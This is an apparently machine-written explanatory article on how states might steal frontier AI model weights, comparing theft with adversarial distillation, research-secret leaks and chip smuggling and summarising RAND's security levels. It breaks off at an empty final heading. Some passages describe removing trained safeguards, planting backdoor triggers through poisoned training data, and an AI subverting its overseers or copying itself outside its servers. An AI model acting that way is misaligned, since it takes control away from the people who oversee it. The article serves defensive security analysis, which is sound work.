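# Theft of frontier AI model weights by a rival state, and what it does to the leading developer

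## What model weights are and why a state would want them

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model without the company that made it. The leading American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep the weights of their best models secret. Officials and security researchers in the United States now see those weights as a likely target for foreign intelligence services, above all China's. Their concern is with frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability reached at the time. No state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights, so the debate rests largely on analogy, forecasts and scenarios.

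### How training produces a file worth stealing

Most current models are neural networks, which pass an input through layers of simple processing units, with each layer transforming it further. Every connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, describes weights as numerical values that come out of training on numerous examples. The developer feeds the network an immense quantity of text, images and other material, and when the network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with an advisory panel drawn from over 30 countries and international organisations, describes two main stages of training. Pre-training gives the model its broad base of information and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds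 of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the model for particular uses.

Inference means running the finished model, which happens every time someone asks it a question. The weights normally stay fixed while it runs. Training and inference both need compute, the processing capacity of chips, but training a model takes far more than answering a question. In a 2024 study of how to secure weights, the American research organisation RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being a fragment of a word. On those figures, which are now old, the money that trained GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

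At the end of all this, the developer has a file. The study's researchers told SecurityWeek that weights are "really just a very, very long series of numbers", in some models trillions of them. A trillion numbers at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a hard disk that anyone can buy. Finding the right values is expensive because it takes chips, data, engineering and failed attempts. Once the developer has found them, copying the file costs no more than copying any other file of the same size.

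Older industrial espionage seldom gave the thief something so ready to use. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, his testimony to a US commission on relations with China, gave the example of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, a tool for making advanced chips that is difficult to build even with stolen designs and takes decades of experience to keep running. Stealing weights is more like stealing the working machine than its designs. *Certified Safe (2024)*, a proposal for government approval of frontier models, describes access to weights as "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself". That is true for using the model, but a thief would not gain the developer's knowledge of how to make the next one. *AI Emergency Preparedness (2024)*, a study of the US government's readiness for AI threats, quotes a more careful claim that in some cases, though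 not all, a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of the training cost. Running the model requires chips for inference and knowledge of its architecture, the arrangement of its layers. RAND considered the architecture harder to protect than the weights, and thought a thief might infer it from them anyway.

### What changes once a copy is outside

Closed developers sell access to a model but keep the weights. The model runs on the developer's servers, and customers receive only its answers. The commercial reason is that a competitor with the weights could offer the same model without having paid to train it. RAND added a public reason to protect the weights, which is that the risks from future models may become a matter of national security.

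Hosting the model also lets the developer enforce its safeguards against harmful use. Some are trained into the weights, such as a tendency to refuse certain requests. Others are outside the model, such as filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring of customers, and the power to close an account.

When a thief copies a model's weights, the systems that surrounded the model stay on the developer's servers. The model's trained refusals are copied with the weights, but further training can undo them. Most of the evidence for this comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues found that users can remove the safeguards of such models more easily than those of closed models, that developers cannot make users install a fix, and that nobody can recall the copies. They expected similar risks from stolen closed weights, potentially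 without any of the precautions that a developer can take before publishing. A thief would also not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that give companies a reason to be careful.

Theft could also weaken the safeguards on the version of the model that the developer still sells. Malicious users may be able to study open-weight models to find flaws in similar closed ones, according to Bengio and colleagues. A thief with an exact copy could presumably do this better.

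### Why a state would want one

*Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post that its author, Banerjee, describes as hastily written, gives the fullest plain list of motives. It is useful mainly because he doubts several of them. Lohn, who works on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, discusses some of the same motives for China in particular. He told the commission in April 2026 that China's motives for stealing AI had been limited until recently, but that this was changing.

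Lohn's first reason for the change was cyber operations, where the leading models were starting to give a tactical advantage. XBow, a company that uses AI to look for security flaws, had topped a public leaderboard the year before by finding more of them than any human. Anthropic's Mythos model had caused a stir among specialists. Chinese operators already use American models for this kind of work. Lohn described an attacker who linked about twenty AI models to attack real victims with quite ordinary techniques. The attacker used Anthropic's models, and Anthropic published an account of the operation. Anthropic could not have observed the activity if the attacker had used a stolen copy running on Chinese servers. Still, Lohn thought the larger worry, that AI will substantially increase China's capacity for intrusion, was so far more hypothetical than real.

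Intelligence services are also interested in what the models have already found. Lohn noted that the AI companies hold a backlog of thousands of newly discovered vulnerabilities. Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that US officials disclosed in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software capable of breaking some encryption standards. World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高* reports a warning from the National Security Agency (NSA) that an adversary who obtained the discoveries, by theft or by its own research, could in theory decrypt a large amount of sensitive Western data. The NSA and other officials also said that the risk was not immediate and widespread, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. A spy would not strictly need the weights to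 get these discoveries, but the same companies hold both.

There is much less evidence about other military and security uses. Banerjee mentions mass surveillance and weapons development using a model whose safeguards have been trained away. These uses are plausible, but a state may not need to steal a model for them, because it may have a domestic one that is nearly as good. Lohn put Chinese models about half a year behind the leading American ones. If that is right, theft would let China start roughly half a year sooner in any field where its own models will soon be good enough.

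A state could also use stolen weights to speed up its AI research, and that gain can compound. Banerjee imagines a future OpenAI model, used only internally, that makes AI research five times as fast. A lagging country that stole it could speed up its own research by the same factor, which he thinks would make it much easier to overtake the leader. The argument depends on the size of the speedup, and he says that without one the model may not be worth so much. He also expects the weights alone to reveal little about how the developer built the model beyond its architecture, unless the developer trained it on internal documents.

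In Banerjee's example, the thief takes a model that is not on sale, and Lohn treats that unavailability as a separate motive for theft. A state can buy access to a released model through a front company, or train its own model on the outputs, which is called distillation. It can do neither with a model that outsiders cannot reach, as was the case with Mythos in the spring of 2026. Draft announcements that Anthropic had exposed by mistake, described in The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), called it far ahead of any other model in cyber capabilities and outlined early access for a small group of customers. Lohn said that if China wanted to know what Mythos could do, it would have to steal it. Developers who hold a model back because it is dangerous therefore give a foreign service more reason to steal it.

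Selling the weights seems a poor motive for stealing them. Banerjee supposes that another government might pay $100 million or more, but gives two reasons to doubt that figure. If open-weight models are only a couple of months behind the frontier, the buyer gains little over what it can download for free. It also couldn't expect to make money by offering the model to the public, because the original developer has more chips and lower costs.

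Publishing the stolen weights is a motive that is harder to dismiss. Lohn thinks that Chinese developers, unlike American ones, are competing for reach more than for the highest capability, with free models that are good enough for many purposes and undercut American services. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, found that releasing open-weight models is a deliberate Chinese strategy to expand global dependence. Giving away a stolen frontier model would seem to suit that strategy. Banerjee objects that the developer could easily recognise its own model, for instance by a hidden response to a secret passphrase, and that exposure would do the state serious diplomatic damage. A state could avoid some of this risk by using the stolen model privately to improve its own companies' models and publishing those.

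China also has reasons to leave American models alone. It blocks American AI services, and Lohn reported that, according to the US commerce secretary, it had not bought the American chips that Washington had recently agreed to sell. He suggested that Chinese leaders may fear depending on technology that a foreign power could cut off, and using models that carry their designers' views or hidden triggers. American studies have found that as few as 250 planted documents in the training data can put a trigger into a model. Fear of dependence is a weaker reason to avoid stealing a model than to avoid buying one, because a foreign power cannot cut off a stolen copy. But triggers are a greater concern with a stolen model, since a developer that expects theft might plant them.

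Lohn called the incentives for theft mixed, which seems right for models China can already buy, download or imitate. A state has much more reason to steal a model that is unreleased, well ahead of its own models, and good at finding software flaws or at AI research. Mythos met most of these conditions in April 2026, so Lohn's judgement that the motives are growing is more persuasive than a general claim that China wants American technology.

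### The public record

Bengio and colleagues reported that, as of December 2025, there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights. But RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Neither leak was a theft by a state. Other breaches at AI companies, including an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems and the March 2026 Anthropic leak that exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, showed no sign of involving weights.

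Later reporting has not confirmed a case. In *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story from the autumn of 2026, Alper wrote that there are few known cases of malicious actors stealing weights, but named none. The story was about Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, who had written to five companies asking for data on every known attempt. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that the defences of OpenAI and Anthropic were too weak to stop skilled state hackers, but it did not report a confirmed theft.

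How reassuring this is depends on how likely a theft is to become public. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may never notice. A company that did notice would have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and Lohn found that the few American laws on the subject contain only generic requirements for incident reporting. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on consultations with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, lists better sharing of incident reports as the second most important task in the field, after a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. Some of its authors work for firms that sell AI security. A government that meant to use a stolen model secretly would also be unlikely to announce the theft. If one such theft in five came to light, the absence of public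 reports should lower the odds that a theft has happened by only a fifth. It is better evidence that no state has published or openly sold a stolen model, because the developer would probably have recognised it.

TIME's *Exclusive Report* of April 2025 described a study by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which had learned of an attack on a top American technology company's AI data centre in which the attackers stole intellectual property. The account is second-hand, and Gladstone did not name the company or say that weights were stolen.

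Khanna wrote in his letters that China could wipe out the American lead in AI with a single click by stealing one advanced model's weights. Whether he is right depends on how well developers can keep out a determined state, how much a copy is worth to a thief who lacks the developer's chips and research secrets, and what the developer and its government do next. The government might, for example, decide that the technology is too valuable to leave in private hands.

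## How theft of weights differs from other ways of taking AI technology

Khanna warned about a weights file being copied, but in 2026 American companies and officials mainly accused China of mass querying models that their developers already sell. The press tends to call both of these theft, along with leaks of research methods. Each gives the taker something different, and some are easier for the victim to notice than others.

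*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, sorts China's ways around American chip controls into three: getting more compute (by smuggling chips, making its own or using foreign hardware remotely), industrial espionage, and distillation. Espionage should be divided further, because a spy may take a finished model or the knowledge of how to build one. Lawful use of open-weight models also belongs in the comparison, since it gives people a complete set of weights without theft.

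Theft of weights means obtaining a usable copy of a model's weights without the developer's permission and outside its control. The table compares it with the other four ways of taking AI technology.

| | What the taker gets | What it still lacks | How visible the taking is | Can the taker repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | A working copy of one model | The developer's chips, later models and most research secrets | The developer may never notice, and cannot watch the copy in use | Only by a new theft for each new model |
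| Distillation | Training data that improves its own model | The original model, and skills that its queries did not draw out | The developer or its cloud partner receives every query, but may not know who is behind it | Yes, with each release, while it can keep getting access |
| Theft of research secrets | Methods that may improve many future models | A finished model, and the compute, data and engineers to build one | Very low, since a conversation can be enough | Yes, while its source still has access |
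| Chip smuggling | Compute for training or inference | Models and know-how | Moderate, since goods and payments have to move | Yes, but it must buy and move every chip |
| Lawful use of open-weight models | A working copy of a published model | Any closed model that is further ahead | Open and legal | Yes, while developers keep publishing |

### Distillation

CNAS lists four ways a distiller can use the responses it collects from another developer's stronger model: to provide new training examples, to expose the step-by-step reasoning that many developers hide from customers, to clean the weaker model's training data, and to grade the weaker model's answers while it learns. The distiller must already have a model of its own, and the chips and engineers to train it. A distilled model learns only from the responses its developer collected, whereas a stolen copy has all the abilities of the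 original, including any that nobody has tested for.

Distillation is an ordinary technique that developers use to make cheaper versions of their own large models, and OpenAI offers customers tools for it. CNAS uses the term "adversarial distillation" only for large-scale extraction through unauthorised access, on behalf of a foreign adversary or companies under its jurisdiction.

Most of the detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic, which does not offer its Claude models commercially in China. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through approximately 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000, less than 1 per cent of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three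 abroad. The companies wanted Claude's skills in reasoning, coding and using software tools. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also had Claude write censorship-safe answers to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from such subjects.

Anthropic said it had high confidence in these attributions. It relied on network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same activity. Some of the Moonshot data matched the public profiles of the company's senior staff. Anthropic did not release the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check this evidence.

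The MiniMax campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to that model. Someone who had stolen the weights of the older model could not have switched this way, because stolen weights don't include the developer's later improvements.

The largest campaign came later. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported on a letter of 10 June in which Anthropic told two senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen AI lab had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. The campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, averaging about 640,000 exchanges a day. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and Osmonbekov (2026)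 reported that it was asking the government for protection against them. Both facts are reasons to want independent confirmation of the numbers, though neither shows that they are wrong.

The February total of sixteen million exchanges came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens, according to an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, cited by CNAS. Even a third of that, the share CNAS uses for comparison, would be 50 to 133 billion tokens. That is 8 to 21 times the set of worked examples used to train DeepSeek's R1 model, which the research group Epoch AI put at 6.4 billion tokens, so the difference is closer to one order of magnitude than the "orders of magnitude" CNAS describes. The exchanges were also split very unevenly. If they were all of similar length, MiniMax received roughly 120 to 325 billion tokens and DeepSeek only about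 1.4 to 3.8 billion, less than the R1 set. These figures cover only what Anthropic detected on its own service, and DeepSeek may have taken far more elsewhere.

The US government took up the accusation in a memo of 23 April 2026, in which Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. The memo named no companies, as Defense One (2026) noted, but a State Department cable soon did. TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* listed the same three that Anthropic had accused in February. Kratsios also conceded that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", a passage that Asia Times quoted but much of the coverage of "stolen AI" left out.

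On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, went further in a joint advisory, alleging that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that Moonshot allegedly used 18 American models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for two of its Kimi models. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* says that Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, claiming it was on a par with Fable 5, and that accusations of distillation followed at once.

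The agencies also called DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of data obtained through distillation. DeepSeek's technical report had said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and outside analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

Some details of the advisory are hard to reconcile. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies described a campaign that helped train DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and listed GPT-5 among its targets. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1, so it cannot have helped train the original R1, though it could have contributed to later versions. Published summaries also disagree about which company switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours. SecureWorld names MiniMax,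 as Anthropic had, while Paganini's *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (2026) names Moonshot.

The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld points out that the agencies presented no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated them. If the allegations are true, they show what Chinese companies were willing to do, but they are little evidence of whether an intelligence service has tried to steal weights.

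China's embassy called the April claims "pure slander", as PC Gamer reported, and in September an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the new ones as a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai argue that Washington has stretched an older story about stolen intellectual property to cover distillation. They have a point about the word "stolen". Using false accounts to get round a ban is deceptive and breaks the developer's terms of service, but Osmonbekov notes that current export controls do not cover it, and the developer still has its model to itself. CyberScoop reports that artists, authors and publishers are suing American AI companies for training on their work without permission.

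Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much they gained from distillation. According to CNAS, a proper test would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outside analysts have neither the original model nor the data, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models does not settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in coding and science than in abstract puzzles, which could be because they copied the skills that are easiest to extract or because their developers put their limited compute into the skills that sell. CNAS argues instead that companies in a fiercely competitive market would not keep paying for something useless. That seems right, but distillation could be worth paying for without being the main reason for anyone's progress. Even Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*,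 written in the spring in favour of sanctions, admits that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any particular Chinese developer. The agencies have since asserted that it is central, and they may be relying on intelligence that they have not published.

The developer has some power over a distiller that it would not have over a thief. It can close the distiller's accounts, and the agencies suggested giving suspected distillers subtly worse answers without telling them. But the developer does not see all use of its model. Amazon's cloud service, for instance, promises customers that it will not share their queries or the answers with the model's developer. A company with a stolen copy could distil as much as it liked on its own machines, where the developer could not detect or stop it.

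### Research secrets

A developer's research secrets are the unpublished methods, code, data recipes and know-how it uses to build models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that extends the earlier study of weights, examines one part of these secrets, algorithmic insights. These are techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. They cover the design and first training of a model, its later refinement and ways to run it more efficiently. The definition excludes the weights themselves, raw data and anything already public.

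Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute needed to train a language model to a fixed standard about every eight months, a nearly threefold saving each year. A rival that learned the latest methods could therefore train a more capable model with the same chips.

A thief can use stolen weights at once, whereas a stolen insight helps with the next model it trains and perhaps several after that. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A thief that stole the method before its inventors published it would have had no new model to run, but could have made every language model it trained afterwards more usable. They conclude that some insights are in some respects more strategically valuable than any single model. This holds only for a thief with the compute,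 data and engineers to apply them. China's leading developers already train large models, so stolen insights would be more useful to China than to a country that has never trained one.

A company's secret methods are harder to contain than its weights. It can keep the weights on a few guarded servers, but the methods are in code on researchers' computers, in internal documents and messages, and in people's memories, and many employees need them for their work. A highly valuable secret may also be small or lightly protected. Experts told RAND that the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design modern language models rely on, was simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

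Dean (2025) gives rough numbers for the difference in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario of very fast AI progress. He supposes that an attacker needs to take about 2 terabytes to get a frontier model's weights, but only about 1 kilobyte a month, roughly a paragraph of text, to keep up with the most useful research secrets. Dean calls this a difference of around a million times, although his figures give two billion. He also estimated that around 1,000 employees of the leading American company had fairly broad access to such secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory. These are assumptions for a forecast, and a useful secret could easily be longer than a paragraph, as in RAND's example of a complete training system with tens of thousands of lines of code. Even so, limits on how much data can leave a building may stop someone from copying weights,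 but they would not stop an employee from passing on a paragraph they have memorised.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five insight security levels. These match the same five grades of attacker as RAND's levels for weights, from amateurs to top-priority operations by the most capable states. The researchers drew on a May 2025 workshop and exchanges with 20 experts, and identified 44 ways secrets could leak. The experts considered it highly feasible for every grade of attacker to spy through people and to exploit weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures.

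The first two levels are ordinary good practice. The third adds formal rules for classifying information, programmes against insider threats, divided networks and checks on suppliers. RAND thinks AI companies can probably start on it now. At the top two levels, researchers would work in isolated, shielded facilities, with government-standard vetting and limits on their travel and communication. Some of this may be impossible without the government's help. The main principle throughout is compartmentalisation, which means that each person and system holds a smaller part of the whole.

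Applying that principle to secrets slows research more than applying it to weights, because researchers make progress partly by talking to one another. A company may therefore choose a lower security level for its secrets, and RAND gives the example of level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights. Guarding the secrets still requires protecting the weights, because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. RAND does not say which secrets deserve protection or estimate how much any particular theft would harm the victim.

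The criminal case against Linwei Ding belongs in this category. In 2024 the US Justice Department charged Ding, a former Google software engineer, with taking trade secrets about AI and passing them to two companies in China. *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), an Axios story about distillation, also mentions the indictment, which shows how the categories get mixed. Prosecutors accused Ding of taking secrets from inside Google, whereas a distiller sends queries from outside. The case is evidence that insiders are a real concern for AI developers, but it does not show that anyone can remove a frontier model's weights, and the alleged recipients were companies.

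### Chips and published models

Smuggled chips come with no model or methods, but a weight thief needs chips to run its copy, and a distiller needs them to train on the answers it has collected. Anthropic therefore argues that export controls on chips also limit distillation. CNAS notes that the American developer's computers produce those answers, which frees the Chinese company's own chips for other uses. Both claims can be true, but the second means that distillation also weakens the controls.

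Chips are also the only item in the table that nobody can copy. A smuggler who wants twice the compute has to find twice as many chips, but someone with a stolen model can run as many copies as their machines allow.

A person who downloads an open-weight model gets the complete weights, as a thief would, but with the publisher's permission and under its licence. Open-weight models move between the United States and China in both directions. American cloud companies offer models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, according to CNAS, and Just Security mentions American companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. It would usually be wrong to call this a transfer of stolen technology.

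The exception is a published model that owes part of its ability to unauthorised distillation. Once a Chinese company has released such a model, others can download it or distil from it without using an American service. Just Security cites an analysis which found that abilities extracted by a few Chinese laboratories were spreading this way to others that controls on named companies could not easily reach. According to CNAS, a Chinese military unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a company on a system that runs on DeepSeek's models. If those models contain abilities that DeepSeek extracted from Claude or GPT, the unit has benefited from American work without stealing any weights.

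### Cases that test the definition

Foreign hackers could break into a developer's data centre and run its best unreleased model there without removing the weights. They would be using the developer's chips, possibly without the model's outer safeguards. For a state short of chips, this could be more useful than a copy for a while. It is still not theft of weights, because the developer can end it by shutting down the machines. The intruders would then keep only the answers they had saved, like a distiller with unusually good access.

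Dean describes something close to this, though he is writing about an AI system that escapes control, not human intruders. In "partial subversion", the system runs work that nobody is monitoring, and its overseers either do not know or cannot regain control without switching the computers off entirely. In "full subversion", it also controls the switches, so people would have to alter the hardware to stop it. Hackers in that position would be much harder to remove, but the model would still be in the developer's building. In practice, this is hard to separate from theft, because anyone who can secretly run a model on its owner's servers may also be able to copy it. A developer that discovered such an intrusion could not safely assume that the weights had not been copied.

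Stealing an older checkpoint, a version of the weights saved earlier in the model's development, is theft of weights but may not be theft of a frontier model. That depends on how the checkpoint compares with the models the thief already has, and its age is a poor guide to that. If Chinese models are about half a year behind, as Lohn estimated, a checkpoint roughly equal to the best American model of a year ago would give Chinese developers little that they lacked. But an old checkpoint of an unreleased model could still be better than any model on sale. A checkpoint saved before post-training would have much of the model's broad knowledge but few of its finished skills, so the thief would have to do the rest of the training itself.

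The last case is "self-exfiltration", which Dean defines as an AI system copying itself outside the servers where its overseers meant it to stay. For the developer the result resembles theft, since a copy is now beyond its control. Whether a state has gained anything depends on where the copy ends up. If a foreign intelligence service had persuaded or tricked the model into sending its weights abroad, this would be theft by a state, with the model acting as a disloyal employee. If the copy were running on rented machines that no government knew about, the developer would have to find it and shut it down, but its rivals would gain nothing until one of them got hold of it.

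## How well developers can defend against a state

Security that stops a criminal gang may hardly slow an intelligence service. In its 2024 study of model weight security, RAND therefore sorted attackers into five classes by money, staff, skills and existing access, and matched each class with a security level, from SL1 to SL5. A developer at a given level can probably stop attackers in the matching class and any class below it.

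### RAND's five attackers

| Level | Attacker | Examples | What the developer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers | Ordinary commercial security products, good password rules |
| SL2 | Professionals trying their luck | Skilled individuals, capable groups on low-priority targets | Best practice throughout the company, weights kept only on servers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access, software that makes the weights hard to copy, two independent layers of defence |
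| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations that the strongest states put first | A completely isolated network, very few trusted suppliers, eight layers |

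RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and senior staff of AI companies. They listed 38 ways to get at weights, mostly through network intrusion, insiders, compromised suppliers or physical access. The experts rated how feasible each was for each class of attacker, and the researchers used the ratings to decide which defences belonged at which level. Eight of the 38 were probably out of reach for the first three classes but feasible for states.

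Few companies plan for anything like the fifth class. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an operation comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. They spend years and up to $1 billion on the job, and use access their state has built up over decades. The fourth class is the routine work of state intelligence agencies, and RAND thought the top cyber nations could run more than 100 such operations a year. The same agency can therefore belong to either class, depending on how much it wants the target.

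RAND is more cautious about SL5, the highest of its security levels. It says a system at any of the first four levels "can likely thwart" the attackers that level is meant to stop, but an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations. A state can also improve its odds by trying repeatedly. If a developer had a 95 per cent chance of stopping each of 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 64 per cent.

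The levels cover only the theft or copying of weights, and leave out research secrets, sabotage of the model and misuse by paying customers. They also do not specify which models need which protection. RAND assumed a foreign state working in secret, and warned that a developer would find it much harder to protect its weights from a government that uses its powers at home.

A single number can also hide a weak spot. RAND's researchers stressed that extra spending on defenses against one kind of threat does not make up for a gap in defenses against another. If a company has excellent network security but has forgotten a copy of the weights on a poorly guarded machine, an attacker could still steal them from there.

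### Where the developers stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. The report cited two people familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters story in Daily Sabah, and Reuters could not verify it. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and well below what they would need against China. Gupta also quotes Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who had led intelligence operations at the NSA, as saying that the companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to". RAND thanked Neuberger for contributing to the study behind the SL scale.

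Two anonymous sources are thin support for such an exact rating, and RAND did not offer its levels as a certification standard. The companies' replies are better evidence, because neither claimed to be safe from a state. Anthropic said that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that this required continued cooperation between companies and governments. It also accepted that it must invest more against advanced state threats, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*. OpenAI called the security of its models a core priority and said it had many layers of protection, some of which use AI.

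In a 186-page report on the risks of its models, published in August 2026, Anthropic said that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop sophisticated insiders or states that attack through previously unknown software flaws. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, summarises its appendix on weights. Anthropic's protections exclude those two groups and are meant for cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. Anthropic listed ten controls, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights, but redacted caveats on six of them. The redactions may be sensible, since the caveats could help an attacker, but they leave outsiders unable to judge how well the controls work.

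Anthropic calls its current protections ASL-3, which is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 requires a model at ASL-3 to be highly protected against non-state attackers who try to steal its weights. That month Anthropic also narrowed the standard. It had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. RAND's SL3 has no such exception for insiders. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 in full and still fall a little short of SL3, which would fit Rosen's description.

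These limits matter more now that Anthropic has a model it intends to use only internally. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses this system, which the company calls Model 2 and which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. He thinks its theft would be extremely bad and that ASL-3 precautions are not good enough for it. A state would also have more reason to steal Model 2 than a model it could buy.

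Anthropic expects protecting its model weights to get harder, according to ai.rud.is. It rents computing from more and more providers, some with weaker security than others, and it thinks AI is improving faster than defences are. Its efforts to stop distillation and check customers' identities also make theft more attractive by comparison, since it becomes harder to use the model without safeguards in any other way. This probably matters little for ordinary companies, which could not steal the weights anyway, but a state could, and might do so once its companies had lost their fraudulent accounts.

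The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an April 2026 incident in which a few contractors at data-labelling suppliers had gained unauthorised access to several Anthropic models. They could reach Mythos Preview, one of the most capable, for about two weeks. Anthropic closed the gap within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it found out from an outside tip. Nobody took any weights. A foreign service would presumably have been more careful than these contractors to avoid notice.

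Much less is public about security at Google, Meta and xAI. The Financial Times rated only OpenAI and Anthropic. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists all three among twelve companies with published policies on the risks of frontier models, but these policies describe what the companies intend to do and are poor evidence of which attackers they could stop today. Anthropic's claim that no frontier developer is ready to defend against a state would include them, although Anthropic cannot inspect its competitors' networks.

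### Hiring from the intelligence services

A foreign intelligence service can bypass a company's network defences by recruiting someone who already has access. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk, and AI companies have begun to hire people who have worked on the problem for governments. According to *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and Anthropic has hired people from American intelligence to watch for risks among its staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, sits on OpenAI's board. A former deputy director of the CIA advises Anthropic on national security.

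The companies have also changed how their staff work. In 2024 OpenAI began what it calls information tenting, which limits each secret project to a named group. While the o1 model, code-named Strawberry, was in development, employees had to check that a colleague was in the "Strawberry tent" before discussing it in a shared office, according to Babel's *FT*, a summary of a July 2025 Financial Times report. OpenAI also put much of its technology on computers with no internet connection, fitted fingerprint scanners to some doors, and blocked all internet traffic it had not specifically approved. At Meta, other employees cannot enter the Superintelligence Lab's building, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit.

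Anthropic told investors in its stock-market filing that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities", and warned that states and competitors could put pressure on people after it had hired them. Former intelligence officers can help a company recognise such approaches, but they no longer have the government's files or legal powers. A company that tightened its screening by treating a person's background as a warning sign would lose people it needs, since many of the industry's researchers are of Asian origin. Babel mentions concern about growing xenophobia at American technology companies.

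### What SL5 would require

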